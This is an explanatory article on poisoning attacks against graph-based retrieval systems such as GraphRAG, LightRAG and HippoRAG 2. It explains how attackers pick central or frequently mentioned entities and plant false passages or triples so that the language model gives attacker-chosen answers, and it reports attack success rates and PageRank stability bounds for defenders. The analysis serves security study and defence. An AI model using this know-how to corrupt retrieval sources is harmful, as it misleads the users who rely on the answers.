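# Attacks on High-Degree and Central Nodes in Knowledge Graphs Used for Retrieval

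## How a graph-based retrieval system turns text into answers

A knowledge graph is a network whose nodes are entities, such as people, places and companies, and whose edges are named relations between them. Voice assistants and some systems that answer questions with a language model look up facts in such graphs. A few entities in a large graph usually have far more edges than the rest. Security researchers have begun to ask whether tampering with those entities changes the most answers, and whether the graph's structure could also help protect it.

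Anyone can edit Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's knowledge graph, and in July 2018 someone added a date of death to its entry for the comic-book writer Stan Lee, who was still alive. CinemaBlend's *Siri Is Telling People Stan Lee Died Yesterday* (2018) describes a teenager asking Apple's Siri how old Lee was and hearing that he had died on July 2. Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018) traced the answer to the Wikidata edit, which seems to have lasted less than a day.

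The question was about Lee's age, but the edit was to a different field. The same false date could also have made answers wrong about whether Lee was still living, or which comics writers died that year. A question about the characters Lee created would have used the same well-connected entry, but the answer would have been unaffected because it didn't depend on the date. Unlike Siri in 2018, newer systems use a language model to read retrieved evidence, but they depend on stored facts in much the same way, with more steps between the fact and the answer.

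A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the graph as $\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{T})$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of entities, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of relations, and $\mathcal{T} \subseteq \mathcal{E} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{E}$ the set of triples. One of its examples chains two triples, that Cardiff is located in Wales and that the United Kingdom contains Wales, to conclude that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom. Each triple in such a chain is a hop, and a question that needs more than one hop is a multi-hop question.

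Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches outside material when a question arrives and gives it to a language model along with the question. In plain retrieval, an encoder turns the question and every stored passage into vectors, and the system picks the $k$ passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024, *PoisonedRAG*). Because the system scores each passage separately, it can miss one that holds the second half of a two-hop answer but looks nothing like the question. Graph-based retrieval, which many authors call GraphRAG, instead uses a knowledge graph to select the evidence.

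### One passage through the pipeline

Most of these systems build the graph themselves from ordinary text. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Microsoft's GraphRAG, uses a short news item about a chipmaker called NeoChip as its example. According to the item, NeoChip's shares rose in their first week of trading, Quantum Systems acquired it in 2016, and it makes low-power processors.

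The system first cuts documents into chunks. Longer chunks require fewer calls to the language model, but the model tends to miss material near the start of each one. For every chunk, the model lists the entities and the relationships between them and writes a short description of each. From the NeoChip item, it extracts the entities NeoChip and Quantum Systems and the relationship that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public. The end of that ownership is not in the item, so the model inferred it. Edge and colleagues regard extraction as a kind of summarising and accept such inferences as a normal part of it. Because the graph contains the model's interpretation of the text, a false sentence in the source may be altered when it enters the graph, or may not enter it at all.

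Next comes merging. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, put extraction and merging compactly. Each chunk $c_i$ yields a small graph, and the full graph is their union:

$$G_i = f_{\text{extract}}(c_i), \qquad G_{\text{merged}} = \bigcup_{i=1}^{m} G_i$$

The union only works if the system recognises that two mentions refer to the same thing. Edge and colleagues matched names by exact spelling, so "NeoChip" in fifty chunks becomes one node, while a variant spelling would become a second node. The number of times a relationship is repeated becomes the weight of its edge. The model then condenses all the descriptions of a node into one. A false sentence in one document can therefore end up beside everything else the collection holds about NeoChip, and true sentences from other documents can outweigh it.

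Merging can fail. Wen and colleagues point out that the system uses pronouns and other referring expressions to decide which mentions belong together, so small changes to these expressions can split one entity into several disconnected nodes. Edge and colleagues are less worried about duplicates, because they usually end up in the same cluster at the next step and the model summarises them together.

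Next, an algorithm called Leiden detects communities, which are groups of nodes densely connected to one another. It divides the graph into communities, then divides those again until no further split is possible. At each level, every node belongs to exactly one community. The language model writes a summary of each community before anyone asks a question. When a community holds more material than fits in the model's input, the system prioritizes edges between well-connected nodes.

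GraphRAG can answer from this index in two ways. For a broad question about the whole collection, it shuffles the community summaries, splits them into batches, and has the model draft a partial answer from each batch and score its helpfulness from 0 to 100. It discards answers that score zero and passes the rest, highest score first, to a final model call that writes the answer. For a question about particular things, a local mode gathers the entities, relations, text chunks and community summaries most relevant to the question, and the model answers from these. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on attacks against this local mode.

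### Other designs

*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the extraction and merging steps but drops the communities. It gives each entity and each relation a text entry with one or more short keys. When a question arrives, a language model extracts specific and thematic keywords from it. The system matches the specific keywords to entities and the thematic ones to relations, then adds the immediate neighbours of whatever matched. The software has changed since the paper. Its project page, HKUDS's *LightRAG*, lists five query modes, and the default one combines both graph lookups with plain retrieval of text chunks. A poisoned passage can therefore reach the model in a default installation even if extraction added nothing from it to the graph. According to the page, LightRAG also stops updating an entity's description by default once the entity has more than a set number of source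 chunks, so later text may not change the entry for a frequently mentioned entity.

*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes HippoRAG 2, which uses a graph to choose the passages a language model reads. The system extracts triples, adds "synonym" edges between phrases with similar vectors, and makes every passage a node with edges to the phrases it contains. It then runs personalised PageRank, a random walk that keeps restarting at chosen nodes, and gives the model the passages visited most. The first HippoRAG restarted the walk at the entities named in the question. HippoRAG 2 compares the whole question with the stored triples, has a language model discard irrelevant matches, and restarts at phrases from the remaining triples and, with a low weight, at all the passage nodes. If no triples remain, it falls back on plain retrieval.

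With this change, HippoRAG 2 placed an average of 87.1% of the needed passages in its top five results on three multi-hop test sets, compared with 74.6% with the old entity matching. In one example from the paper, the question is which county Erik Hort's birthplace belongs to. A strong plain retriever found the passage on Hort but not the one on his birthplace. HippoRAG 2 matched the question to the triple linking Hort to his birthplace, Montebello, and the walk then retrieved the Montebello passage too.

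Other systems skip the text and query a graph that people or institutions already maintain, such as Wikidata, so a false triple in the graph can reach the retriever without passing through an extraction step. Zhao and colleagues tested four of these systems on Freebase, a large general-knowledge graph, giving each question a subgraph that averaged about 4,200 triples. RoG uses a specially trained model to propose a sequence of relations, then follows that sequence through the graph from the entity in the question. SubgraphRAG scores triples individually and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

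### Where an attacker can act

In most studies, the attacker targets the system through its source text. Zou and colleagues mention edits to Wikipedia, fake news sites and insiders with access to a company's documents, and cite an earlier, conservative estimate that malicious edits are possible in 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. If a system reads a curated graph, the attacker can attack the graph directly, as in the Stan Lee case.

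The stored index is a third place to attack. In LightRAG, it consists of the graph, the vectors for chunks, entities and relations, a cache of earlier model outputs, and a list of documents. HKUDS warns that running the server on a network without authentication makes every endpoint public. The last place is the question itself. Among known attacks on retrieval, Wen and colleagues list queries worded so that the retriever misses the relevant evidence.

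Papers describe an attacker's knowledge with three terms from computer security. An attacker with white-box access can see the target's internals, such as a model's parameters. An attacker with black-box access can't see them, and grey-box access is anything in between. Researchers disagree about which part of the system these terms apply to.

| Paper | Its label | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change |
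| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zou and colleagues | black-box | the target questions | adds passages |
| Zou and colleagues | white-box | the target questions and the retriever's parameters | adds passages |
| Liang and colleagues | black-box | the target questions | adds passages |
| Wen and colleagues | grey-box | the source text and the general design of the pipeline | edits a few words of the source text |
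| Zhao and colleagues | black-box | the target questions and the whole knowledge graph | adds triples |

The "black-box" attacker of Zhao and colleagues can inspect every entity and relation in the graph. The attacker in Liang and colleagues cannot see the graph and has to guess its relations from the wording of the questions. This difference is especially important for attacks on central nodes, because counting a node's edges requires some graph. The attacker in Wen and colleagues has no access to the finished graph, yet chooses targets by their degree (number of edges) and by how many shortest paths run through them. Presumably the attacker runs the same pipeline over the same public text and measures that copy, which would be a good guide to the real graph only if two runs of the extraction model produce similar graphs.

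### Test questions and what counts as success

Three collections of multi-hop questions recur in this literature. The oldest, HotpotQA, has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, which requires first identifying Thom Yorke and then finding his birthday. They call Yorke the "bridge entity", meaning the entity that connects the two facts. Such an entity need not be a bridge in the network sense, which is a node that joins otherwise separate parts of a graph. They also limited bridge entities to a hand-picked set of pages, partly because many kinds of pages link to entities like countries, and most of those pages have little in common with them. HotpotQA therefore probably has few questions that pass through the largest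 hubs, which makes it less suited to testing whether hubs are weak points.

2WikiMultiHopQA has longer chains, of two to four hops, according to *Locate Then Ask* (2022), which uses both sets. MuSiQue has labels showing which questions share a relation, and Liang and colleagues used them to group questions that one false fact could affect. How much the graph helps varies across the three sets. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones (F1). HippoRAG 2 beat the best plain retriever by 71.0 to 61.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 48.6 to 45.7 on MuSiQue, and only 75.5 to 75.3 on HotpotQA.

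New attacks are usually compared with PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues designed against plain retrieval. Each poisoned passage has one part that makes it similar to the target question, so that the retriever selects it, and another that leads the model to the attacker's answer. Adding five such passages per question to a store of 2.7 million clean ones produced the attacker's answer for 97% of target questions in the black-box setting on the Natural Questions dataset. A later text attack, CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses only one passage per question.

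The PoisonedRAG attack succeeds less often against graph-based retrieval than against plain retrieval. When Liang and colleagues ran it on MuSiQue questions, it succeeded 88.4% of the time against plain retrieval, 57.6% against GraphRAG and 59.6% against LightRAG. On their medical questions the drop was smaller, from 69.5% to 58.9% for GraphRAG and 56.8% for LightRAG. They attribute the drop partly to extraction, where the model may leave out the false claim or use the clean text next to it instead, and partly to retrieval that favours well-connected entities over newly planted ones.

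Percentages like these depend on how success is defined. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the system gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. Liang and colleagues use the same rule for targeted attacks, but for untargeted ones they count any answer that differs from the correct one. This looser rule also counts mistakes the system would have made without an attack, and there can be many. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, RoG gave no correct answer to about 35% of the questions in the ComplexWebQuestions dataset before anyone altered the graph.

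Zhao and colleagues report the two outcomes separately. These systems can return several answers to one question. On an easier set, WebQSP, the attack left RoG with no correct answer for 24% of questions, up from 14% without an attack. RoG's first-ranked answer was wrong for 52% of questions, up from 20%, and was one of the attacker's chosen answers for 43%. Depending on the measure, an abstract could therefore give the attack's success rate as 24%, 43% or 52%.

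## What it means for a node to be central

Anyone who wants to attack or protect the most central entity in a knowledge graph must first choose a centrality measure. Shvydun (2025) describes more than 400 in *Zoo of Centralities* and argues that none of them captures importance in general, because importance depends on both the network and the process running over it.

For a very simple graph the choice doesn't matter. In a star, one node has an edge to each of the others and there are no other edges. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, observe that the middle of a star comes first on all the usual measures: it has the most edges, it is closest to everything else, and it lies on the shortest path between any two other nodes. The measures begin to disagree once two stars share a node, as here:

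```
a   b           e
 \ /           /
  H --- x --- K
 / \           \
c   d           f
```

Suppose H and K are cities, the other seven nodes are people, and each edge records that a person has lived in a city. Only x has lived in both. This graph is enough to show how the measures differ, though real knowledge graphs are far larger and contain many cycles.

### Five measures

The degree of a node is the number of edges at it. If $a_{uv}$ is 1 when $u$ and $v$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, then

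$$\deg(v) = \sum_u a_{uv}.$$

H has degree 5, K has 3, x has 2, and the other people have 1 each, which makes them leaves.

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. Let $\sigma_{st}$ be the number of shortest paths between $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ the number of those that pass through $v$. Then

$$C_B(v) = \sum_{\{s,t\}:\ s,t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}.$$

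The example has only one path between any two nodes, so every fraction is 0 or 1 and a node's betweenness is the number of pairs whose path passes through it. Five nodes lie on H's side of x and three on K's side, so x has a betweenness of $5 \times 3 = 15$. The eight nodes other than H form 28 pairs, and only the 6 pairs among x, K, e and f have paths that avoid H, so its betweenness is 22. The same reasoning gives 13 for K. So x has higher betweenness than K, although it has fewer edges.

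Closeness is the inverse of a node's average distance from all the others. With $N$ nodes and $d(v,u)$ for the number of steps between $v$ and $u$,

$$C_C(v) = \frac{N-1}{\sum_{u \neq v} d(v,u)}.$$

H is on average 1.6 steps from the other nodes, x is 1.8 and K is 2.1.

Eigenvector centrality scores a node by the scores of its neighbours:

$$C_E(v) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{u \text{ next to } v} C_E(u),$$

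where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of $a_{uv}$ values. Only the ratios between scores mean anything. If H scores 1, then K scores 0.41 and a scores 0.43, so a person whose one edge leads to the big city outranks the smaller city with its three edges. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LogicPoison*, who attack graph-based retrieval through frequently mentioned entities, note that these scores tend to pile up around the largest hubs.

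PageRank is the share of time that a random walker spends at each node. At each step the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability $\alpha$, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random node:

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-\alpha}{N} + \alpha \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{\deg^{+}(u)},$$

where $\deg^{+}(u)$ is the number of edges leading out of $u$. A node therefore gains more from a neighbour that has a high score and few other edges. The personalised version in HippoRAG 2 differs only in where the jumps land.

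| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness | Eigenvector (H = 1) | PageRank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 5 | 22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.293 |
| x | 2 | 15 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.119 |
| K | 3 | 13 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.184 |
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.067 |
| e, f | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.069 |

K ranks above x on degree and PageRank, and below x on the other three measures. Boldi and Vigna point out that without PageRank's random jumps, a walker on an undirected graph would visit each node exactly in proportion to its degree. Ranking the nodes of an undirected graph by PageRank therefore often gives much the same result as ranking them by degree.

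### Hubs and bridges

A hub is a node whose degree is far above the average of its graph. The average here is 1.8, so H is a hub. A bridge is a node or edge that joins parts of a graph with few other connections between them, whatever its degree. The clearest example is x. H is both a hub and a bridge because it is the only connection between its four leaves and the rest of the graph, so it also ranks first on betweenness.

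Removing H leaves a largest connected piece of 4 nodes, removing x leaves one of 5, and removing K leaves one of 6. Ranking the nodes by betweenness gives the same order of damage, but ranking them by degree puts K above x.

Still, the damage to a question-answering system depends on the questions users ask. To find out how a might be connected to e, the system has to follow the chain from a through H, x and K to e, so losing x breaks the chain. To find out whether e and f have lived in the same city, the system needs only K, so losing H, the largest hub in the graph, would not affect the answer. Betweenness treats every pair of nodes as equally likely to matter, so it would be a poor guide to an attacker's best target if most users asked about the residents of K.

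Some measures look for bridges specifically. One in Shvydun's catalogue, bridging centrality, multiplies a node's betweenness by a "bridging coefficient":

$$\beta(v) = \frac{1/\deg(v)}{\sum_{u \text{ next to } v} 1/\deg(u)}.$$

The coefficient is high for a node with few edges whose neighbours have many. It is 0.94 for x, 0.13 for K and 0.04 for H. Multiplying it by betweenness gives scores of 14.1 for x, 1.7 for K and 1.0 for H, so the hub, H, ranks last.

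A bridge also stops being critical once another path connects the parts it joins. If d had lived in K as well, x's degree would still be 2, but its betweenness would fall from 15 to 6, and removing it would disconnect nobody.

### Directions and types

The edges of a knowledge graph have directions, which partly depend on how the relation is worded. "Person x lived in K" points from the person to the city, while "K was home to x" points from the city to the person. A node's degree is therefore divided into in-degree, the number of edges arriving at the node, and out-degree, the number leaving it.

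If every edge in the example points from a person to a city, H has in-degree 5 and x has in-degree 0. No directed path is longer than one step, so every node, including x, has a betweenness of 0. Reversing only the edge between x and K changes nothing about the people or the cities, but it creates paths from e and f through K and x to H. K's betweenness rises to 4 and x's to 3, while H's stays at 0.

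Closeness has a different problem because some nodes can't reach others. A common fix is to leave unreachable nodes out of the sum, but Boldi and Vigna warn that this strongly favours nodes that few others can reach. Their version of the patched formula is one over the sum of the distances to a node. With all edges pointing to cities, it gives H 1/5 and K 1/3, so the smaller city scores higher because fewer people have lived there. They recommend harmonic centrality instead, which adds up $1/d$ over all the other nodes, counts an unreachable one as zero, and gives H 5 and K 3. PageRank also needs a fix for nodes with no outgoing edges, and different fixes lead to different scores. A knowledge graph that stores dates as nodes could have a great many nodes like this.

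The word "hub" has a second meaning in directed graphs. In HITS, a method for ranking web pages, a good hub is a page that points to many authoritative pages. By that definition, the best hub in the example is x, the node with edges to both cities.

Two nodes can have several types of relation between them. A politician may have been born in a city, studied there and governed it, which adds three to the politician's degree if degree counts edges, but only one if it counts neighbours. Nodes have types as well, and Napoli, Celesti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Typed-Centrality Grounding for Agentic GraphRAG* that ranking all types together is misleading. They compute centrality separately for each type. When nodes of one type have no edges to each other, they add an edge between any two that share a neighbour. In the earlier example, this links people who have lived in the same city. Person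 x, the bridge, shares a city with everyone and now has the highest degree, 6, while a has 4 and e has 2.

Napoli and colleagues tried this on crime data from Greater Manchester, asking a language model which postcode was the most critical bridge in the crime network. The model chose WA14 2SP (betweenness 38.5) with ordinary scores and M1 3EZ (degree 114) with scores computed by type. When asked for the most influential crime with per-type scores, it chose one that had only 2 edges in the full graph but 49 after the linking step.

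It's unclear how much of this change comes from separating the types. Some of it may come from switching measures, since betweenness singled out one postcode and degree the other. Napoli and colleagues argue that centrality scores are larger in a smaller graph because fewer nodes share a fixed total. That is true on average, but the ranking changes because of the new edges between nodes of the same type, since multiplying every score by the same number would leave it unchanged.

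### Split and merged entities

All of these measures assume that each entity is one node. When a language model builds the graph from text, that often isn't so.

Suppose half the documents spell the name of city H differently, so the system creates two nodes for it, one with edges to a and b and the other with edges to c, d and x. The graph no longer has a single largest hub, because the larger H node and K both have degree 3. Those two nodes and x each have a betweenness of 9. The system can no longer connect a to e, although nobody has attacked the graph.

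Merging does the opposite. If c and e are different people with the same name and the system treats them as one, the graph contains a person who seems to have lived in both cities. The merged node has a betweenness of 4, whereas c and e each had 0. It also creates a false second route between the cities, which lowers x's betweenness from 15 to 4.

In *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, Cai and O'Connor (2025) studied how often such mistakes happen by having seven language models extract club memberships from scanned social registers and comparing the results with hand-checked graphs. In the Denver register, 67% of the false edges they sampled came from small misspellings that created a new node, and 19% came from reading two entities as one. Claude Sonnet came within 6% of the true number of nodes in the three registers for which they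 give counts, while the smallest Llama 3 model overshot by 15% to 123%. The models date from 2024, and current ones presumably do better. Cai and O'Connor also found that the usual way of simulating errors, adding or removing nodes and edges at random, failed to reproduce even the direction of the distortions.

Older work on networks of people gives an idea of how much duplicate nodes change centrality rankings. *ALFAA* (2019) corrected a network of OpenStack software developers in which many people appeared under several IDs. The rank correlation between the raw and corrected networks was 0.86 for degree and 0.87 for eigenvector centrality. The broad order stayed similar, but an attacker working from the raw network to find the top few nodes could easily pick some wrong ones.

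Merging errors seem worse for betweenness than for degree. *Resolving Author Name Homonymy to Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks* (2011) estimated that about 20% of the nodes in a network of scientists really stood for several people with the same name. The figure was 11% among one class of hubs, but 68% and 78% among two classes of nodes that link research groups. Two scientists with the same name usually work in different groups, so merging them creates a link between the groups. A ranking by betweenness may therefore put extraction mistakes near the top. These nodes could still be worth attacking, because the retriever follows false connections as readily as true ones.

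Merging can also exaggerate hubs. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) found that telling researchers apart by their initials changed the number of edges by at most about 1% on average, which suggests that the merged researchers had mostly different co-authors. If so, a merged node's degree is nearly the sum of theirs. In the simulations in *Scale-free collaboration networks* (2018), merging flattened the slope of the degree distribution, meaning that relatively more nodes had very many edges, and splitting made it steeper.

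### Document frequency

An attacker who can't see the graph may still be able to read the documents behind it. Xiao and colleagues use document frequency instead, the number of documents that mention an entity:

$$f(e) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\,[\,e \in E(d_i)\,].$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents, $E(d_i)$ is the set of entities that name-recognition software finds in document $d_i$, and the bracket equals 1 if $e$ is in that set and 0 if not. An entity mentioned ten times in one document counts once. Xiao and colleagues rank entities within each type, so people are ranked separately from dates.

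One attack paper argues that an entity's expected degree rises in proportion to its document frequency. The argument assumes a co-occurrence graph, which links entities that appear together in the text. But two of the paper's targets, Microsoft's GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2, link entities through relations that a language model extracts, and in those graphs degree can track document frequency much less closely.

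If a separate document reports each of the eight residences in the example, document frequency equals degree, at 5 for H, 3 for K and 2 for x. If ten documents instead of one report that x lived in K, K's frequency rises to 12 and x's to 11, well above H's 5, but the graph still has a single edge between x and K, perhaps with a larger weight. If a single directory lists all five residents of H and no other document mentions the city, H's frequency is 1 but its degree is still 5. Frequency therefore overrates entities that appear repeatedly in the same fact and underrates those whose many relations come from a few dense documents. Counting exact names can also split an entity's frequency across several spellings, even when the graph represents it as one node.

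Even where frequency correlates closely with degree, it is no better than degree at finding bridges. x can be the only link between the cities while appearing in just two documents. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that frequent entities may not include the rarely mentioned ones that a particular question depends on. Their attack therefore also uses a language model to choose targets by identifying the entities each question needs, which requires the attacker to know the questions.

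## How a node's position changes what is retrieved

A node's position in the graph affects an answer only if some retrieval step depends on that position. Position can matter when a system has too much text and must choose what to keep, adds the neighbours of whatever matched the question, or runs a random walk through the graph.

### Choosing what fits

When a community's material is too long for the language model that summarizes it, Microsoft's GraphRAG (Edge et al.) uses node degree to choose what to include. It ranks the community's edges by the combined degree of their two endpoints, highest first. For each edge in turn, it adds the descriptions of both endpoints, the description of the edge and any related claims, such as dates and events, until it reaches the length limit, and it leaves out the rest.

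Suppose the two cities in the earlier example, H and K, belong to one community whose summary has room for five of its eight edges. The edge between H and x has a combined degree of 7, the edges from H to a, b, c and d have 6 each, the edge between x and K has 5, and the edges from K to e and f have 4 each. The summary therefore includes only edges connected to H, and it leaves out K unless x's description mentions it. The edge between x and K ranks sixth, so it is omitted even though it is the only connection between the two halves of the graph.

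This ordering applies to the smallest communities, many of which presumably fit within the limit. When a larger community exceeds the limit, the system replaces detailed descriptions with summaries of its sub-communities, starting with the sub-community that has the most text. Degree has no direct role in this step, but a fact missing from a sub-community's summary is lost once that summary replaces the descriptions. Each node belongs to only one community per level, so a false statement in a hub's description would directly enter only one summary at the lowest level, even if the hub had neighbours in twenty communities.

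Guo and colleagues describe how LightRAG matches keywords by vector similarity and adds neighbours, but they do not mention ranking by degree. LightRAG then cuts the combined list to a length limit, according to *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), a benchmark of retrieval methods, so the order of the list affects what is kept. In *Under the Covers With LightRAG*, Lee, an engineer at the graph-database company Neo4j, quotes the code that sorts relations by the sum of their endpoints' degrees, the same quantity that GraphRAG uses. The code compares the relations' weights only when two sums are equal. A weak relation between two hubs therefore ranks above a strong one between entities with few connections, and the text chunks behind the relations follow in the same order.

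Lee writes that LightRAG also sorts entities by degree, but the code quoted for that step only records each entity's degree. The current release may also differ from the version Lee examined. Either way, degree only reorders material that the vector search matched or that is one step from a match.

Degree also matters when the retriever collects the neighbours of matched entities, because a node's degree is the number of other entities that would bring it in if they matched. In the example, H is one step from five of the other eight nodes, K from three and x from two. If a question matched one of the eight nodes other than H at random, H would be among its neighbours five times out of eight.

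### Where the random walk goes

HippoRAG and HippoRAG 2 rank passages by personalised PageRank. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a walker at node $i$ steps to node $j$, so that each row of the matrix $P$ adds up to 1. Let $v$ be the list of probabilities of restarting at each node, and $\varepsilon$ the probability of restarting instead of taking a step. The share of time $r$ that the walker spends at each node satisfies

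$$r = \varepsilon v + (1-\varepsilon)P^{\mathsf T} r.$$

Ordinary PageRank, as defined earlier, is the case where $v$ is the same for every node and $\varepsilon = 1-\alpha$, usually 0.15. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu et al., 2024) sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 for the walk from the question's entities and scores each passage by adding up the weights of the phrases in it.

Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

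$$r = \varepsilon \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\varepsilon)^k (P^{\mathsf T})^k v,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps since the last restart. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, half of the total weight comes from walks that have not yet taken a step, a quarter from walks of one step, an eighth from walks of two, and the last eighth from all longer walks. However many edges it has, a hub three or more steps from the question's entities must share that last eighth with everything else the longer walks reach. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, walks of three or more steps would account for 61% of the weight.

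The walk still improves retrieval considerably. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues scored passages using only the question's entities, without the walk, the average share of needed passages in HippoRAG's top five fell from 72.9% to 56.2% across three sets of multi-hop questions.

The table shows how much the weights in the example graph depend on the question. It gives the weights for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ when the walk always restarts at a, always restarts at e, or restarts at each half the time.

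| Node | Degree | Restart at a | Restart at e | Restart at both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 5 | 0.323 | 0.017 | 0.170 |
| K | 3 | 0.010 | 0.316 | 0.163 |
| x | 2 | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| a | 1 | 0.532 | 0.002 | 0.267 |
| b, c, d (each) | 1 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| e | 1 | 0.002 | 0.553 | 0.277 |
| f | 1 | 0.002 | 0.053 | 0.027 |

For a question about who else has lived in e's city, H has a weight of 0.017, about a third of the weight of f, which has only one edge. For a question about a's city, H has a weight of 0.323 and K has almost none.

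On an undirected graph there is an exact relation between these weights and degree. If $r_s(u)$ is the weight of node $u$ when the walk restarts at $s$, then

$$r_s(u) = \frac{\deg(u)}{\deg(s)}\; r_u(s).$$

A high degree makes the fraction large, but global degree does not account for $r_u(s)$, the weight of $s$ in a walk that restarts at $u$. This weight is small if $u$ is far from $s$ or has many other neighbours for the walker to visit. For H and a question about e, the fraction is 5 and $r_u(s)$ is 0.0034.

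An attacker should therefore judge a node by its average weight across the questions people ask. Degree is a reasonable substitute when the attacker doesn't know what those questions will be. An attacker with a sample of the questions can do better. Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, choose targets by their distance from the entities in such a sample.

An attacker would also have to count synonym edges when measuring how connected an entity is. HippoRAG's graph of the MuSiQue collection has about 107,000 distinct triples and, with one of the two encoders tested, about 192,000 synonym edges. Counting only the facts about an entity could therefore miss most of the edges that a random walk can follow.

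### How strongly hubs attract the walk

When all edges have equal weight, the walker is equally likely at each step to move to any neighbour of its current node, whether that neighbour has two edges or two thousand. A hub's advantage comes from the many routes that lead into it. *GraphER* (2026) points out that a hub can collect a high score from its many neighbours even if neither it nor they matched the question well.

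*When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) measured this effect on a graph of documents, using 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test for search agents. Of the ten documents that personalised PageRank ranked highest, 57% on average were among the most connected tenth of the graph. Their mean degree was 182. The paper's own method, which ranked the relevant documents higher, reduced the share to 34% and the mean degree to 67. Since 34% is still far above a tenth, relevant documents may themselves be unusually well connected. If so, only part of the well-connected documents' share is a distortion.

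A hub could keep the system from retrieving a fact it needs. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) names "United States" and "Song" as typical entities where walks end up, and hypothesizes that they divert the walk from the specific entities that connect two facts. This is consistent with Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' analysis of 100 HippoRAG 2 failures. In half of these failures, at least half of the phrases where the walk restarted appeared in the needed passages, yet the walk failed to bring all of those passages into the top five. They don't report how many of these walks drifted to hubs.

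HippoRAG 2 may favour hubs more than its predecessor because of where its random walk restarts. It can restart at up to five phrases, each with a weight of up to about 1, and at every passage in the collection, each with a weight of up to 0.05 that depends on its similarity to the question. If the 11,656 passages in the MuSiQue collection had an average weight of just 0.001, their total would be nearly 12, more than double the phrases' maximum of about 5. Most restarts would then land on passages scattered across the collection, and a phrase that appears in hundreds of them would receive weight from each one.

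Some systems rarely run the walk. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose A2RAG, which searches near the question's entities first, then looks for connections between them, and uses personalised PageRank only as a last resort. They estimate that simple retrieval is enough for about 60% of questions, based on queries from a currency-trading platform and standard multi-hop tests. A node's place in the wider graph would hardly matter for those questions.

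### How far an edit can move the ranking

The equation also gives an upper limit on how much an attacker can change the weights by editing edges. Suppose the attacker changes only the outgoing links of a set of nodes $S$, which turns $P$ into $P'$ and $r$ into $r'$. Subtracting the old equation from the new one gives

$$r' - r = (1-\varepsilon)P'^{\mathsf T}(r'-r) + (1-\varepsilon)(P'-P)^{\mathsf T} r.$$

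Now add up the absolute values of the changes over all nodes, written $\lVert r'-r\rVert_1$. Multiplying by $P'^{\mathsf T}$ can't increase this total, because each row of $P'$ adds up to 1. In the last term, only nodes in $S$ contribute. Each contributes at most twice its old weight, which happens when all its new links lead to different places from its old ones. With $r(S)$ for the combined old weight of the nodes in $S$,

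$$\lVert r'-r\rVert_1 \le (1-\varepsilon)\lVert r'-r\rVert_1 + 2(1-\varepsilon)\,r(S),$$

and therefore

$$\lVert r'-r\rVert_1 \le \frac{2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\, r(S).$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the edited nodes had a combined weight of 0.02, the total change is at most 0.04. Because gains and losses must balance, no node can gain or lose more than 0.02, and two nodes can't swap places if their weights were more than 0.04 apart. A defender could use a limit like this to certify that a small edit can't change certain results. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the same edit could cause a total change of up to 0.23, so frequent restarts make the ranking much more stable.

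Ng, Zheng and Jordan proved a similar result for ordinary PageRank in *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability* (2001). Their limit is $2r(S)/\varepsilon$, which is nearly the same as the limit above when $\varepsilon$ is small. In the first example it is 0.08. They concluded that PageRank is stable as long as the edited pages did not have high scores before the edit. In personalised PageRank, the relevant score is the one for the particular question, so rewiring H's outgoing links could change the weights by a total of at most 0.65 for a question about a, but at most 0.03 for a question about e.

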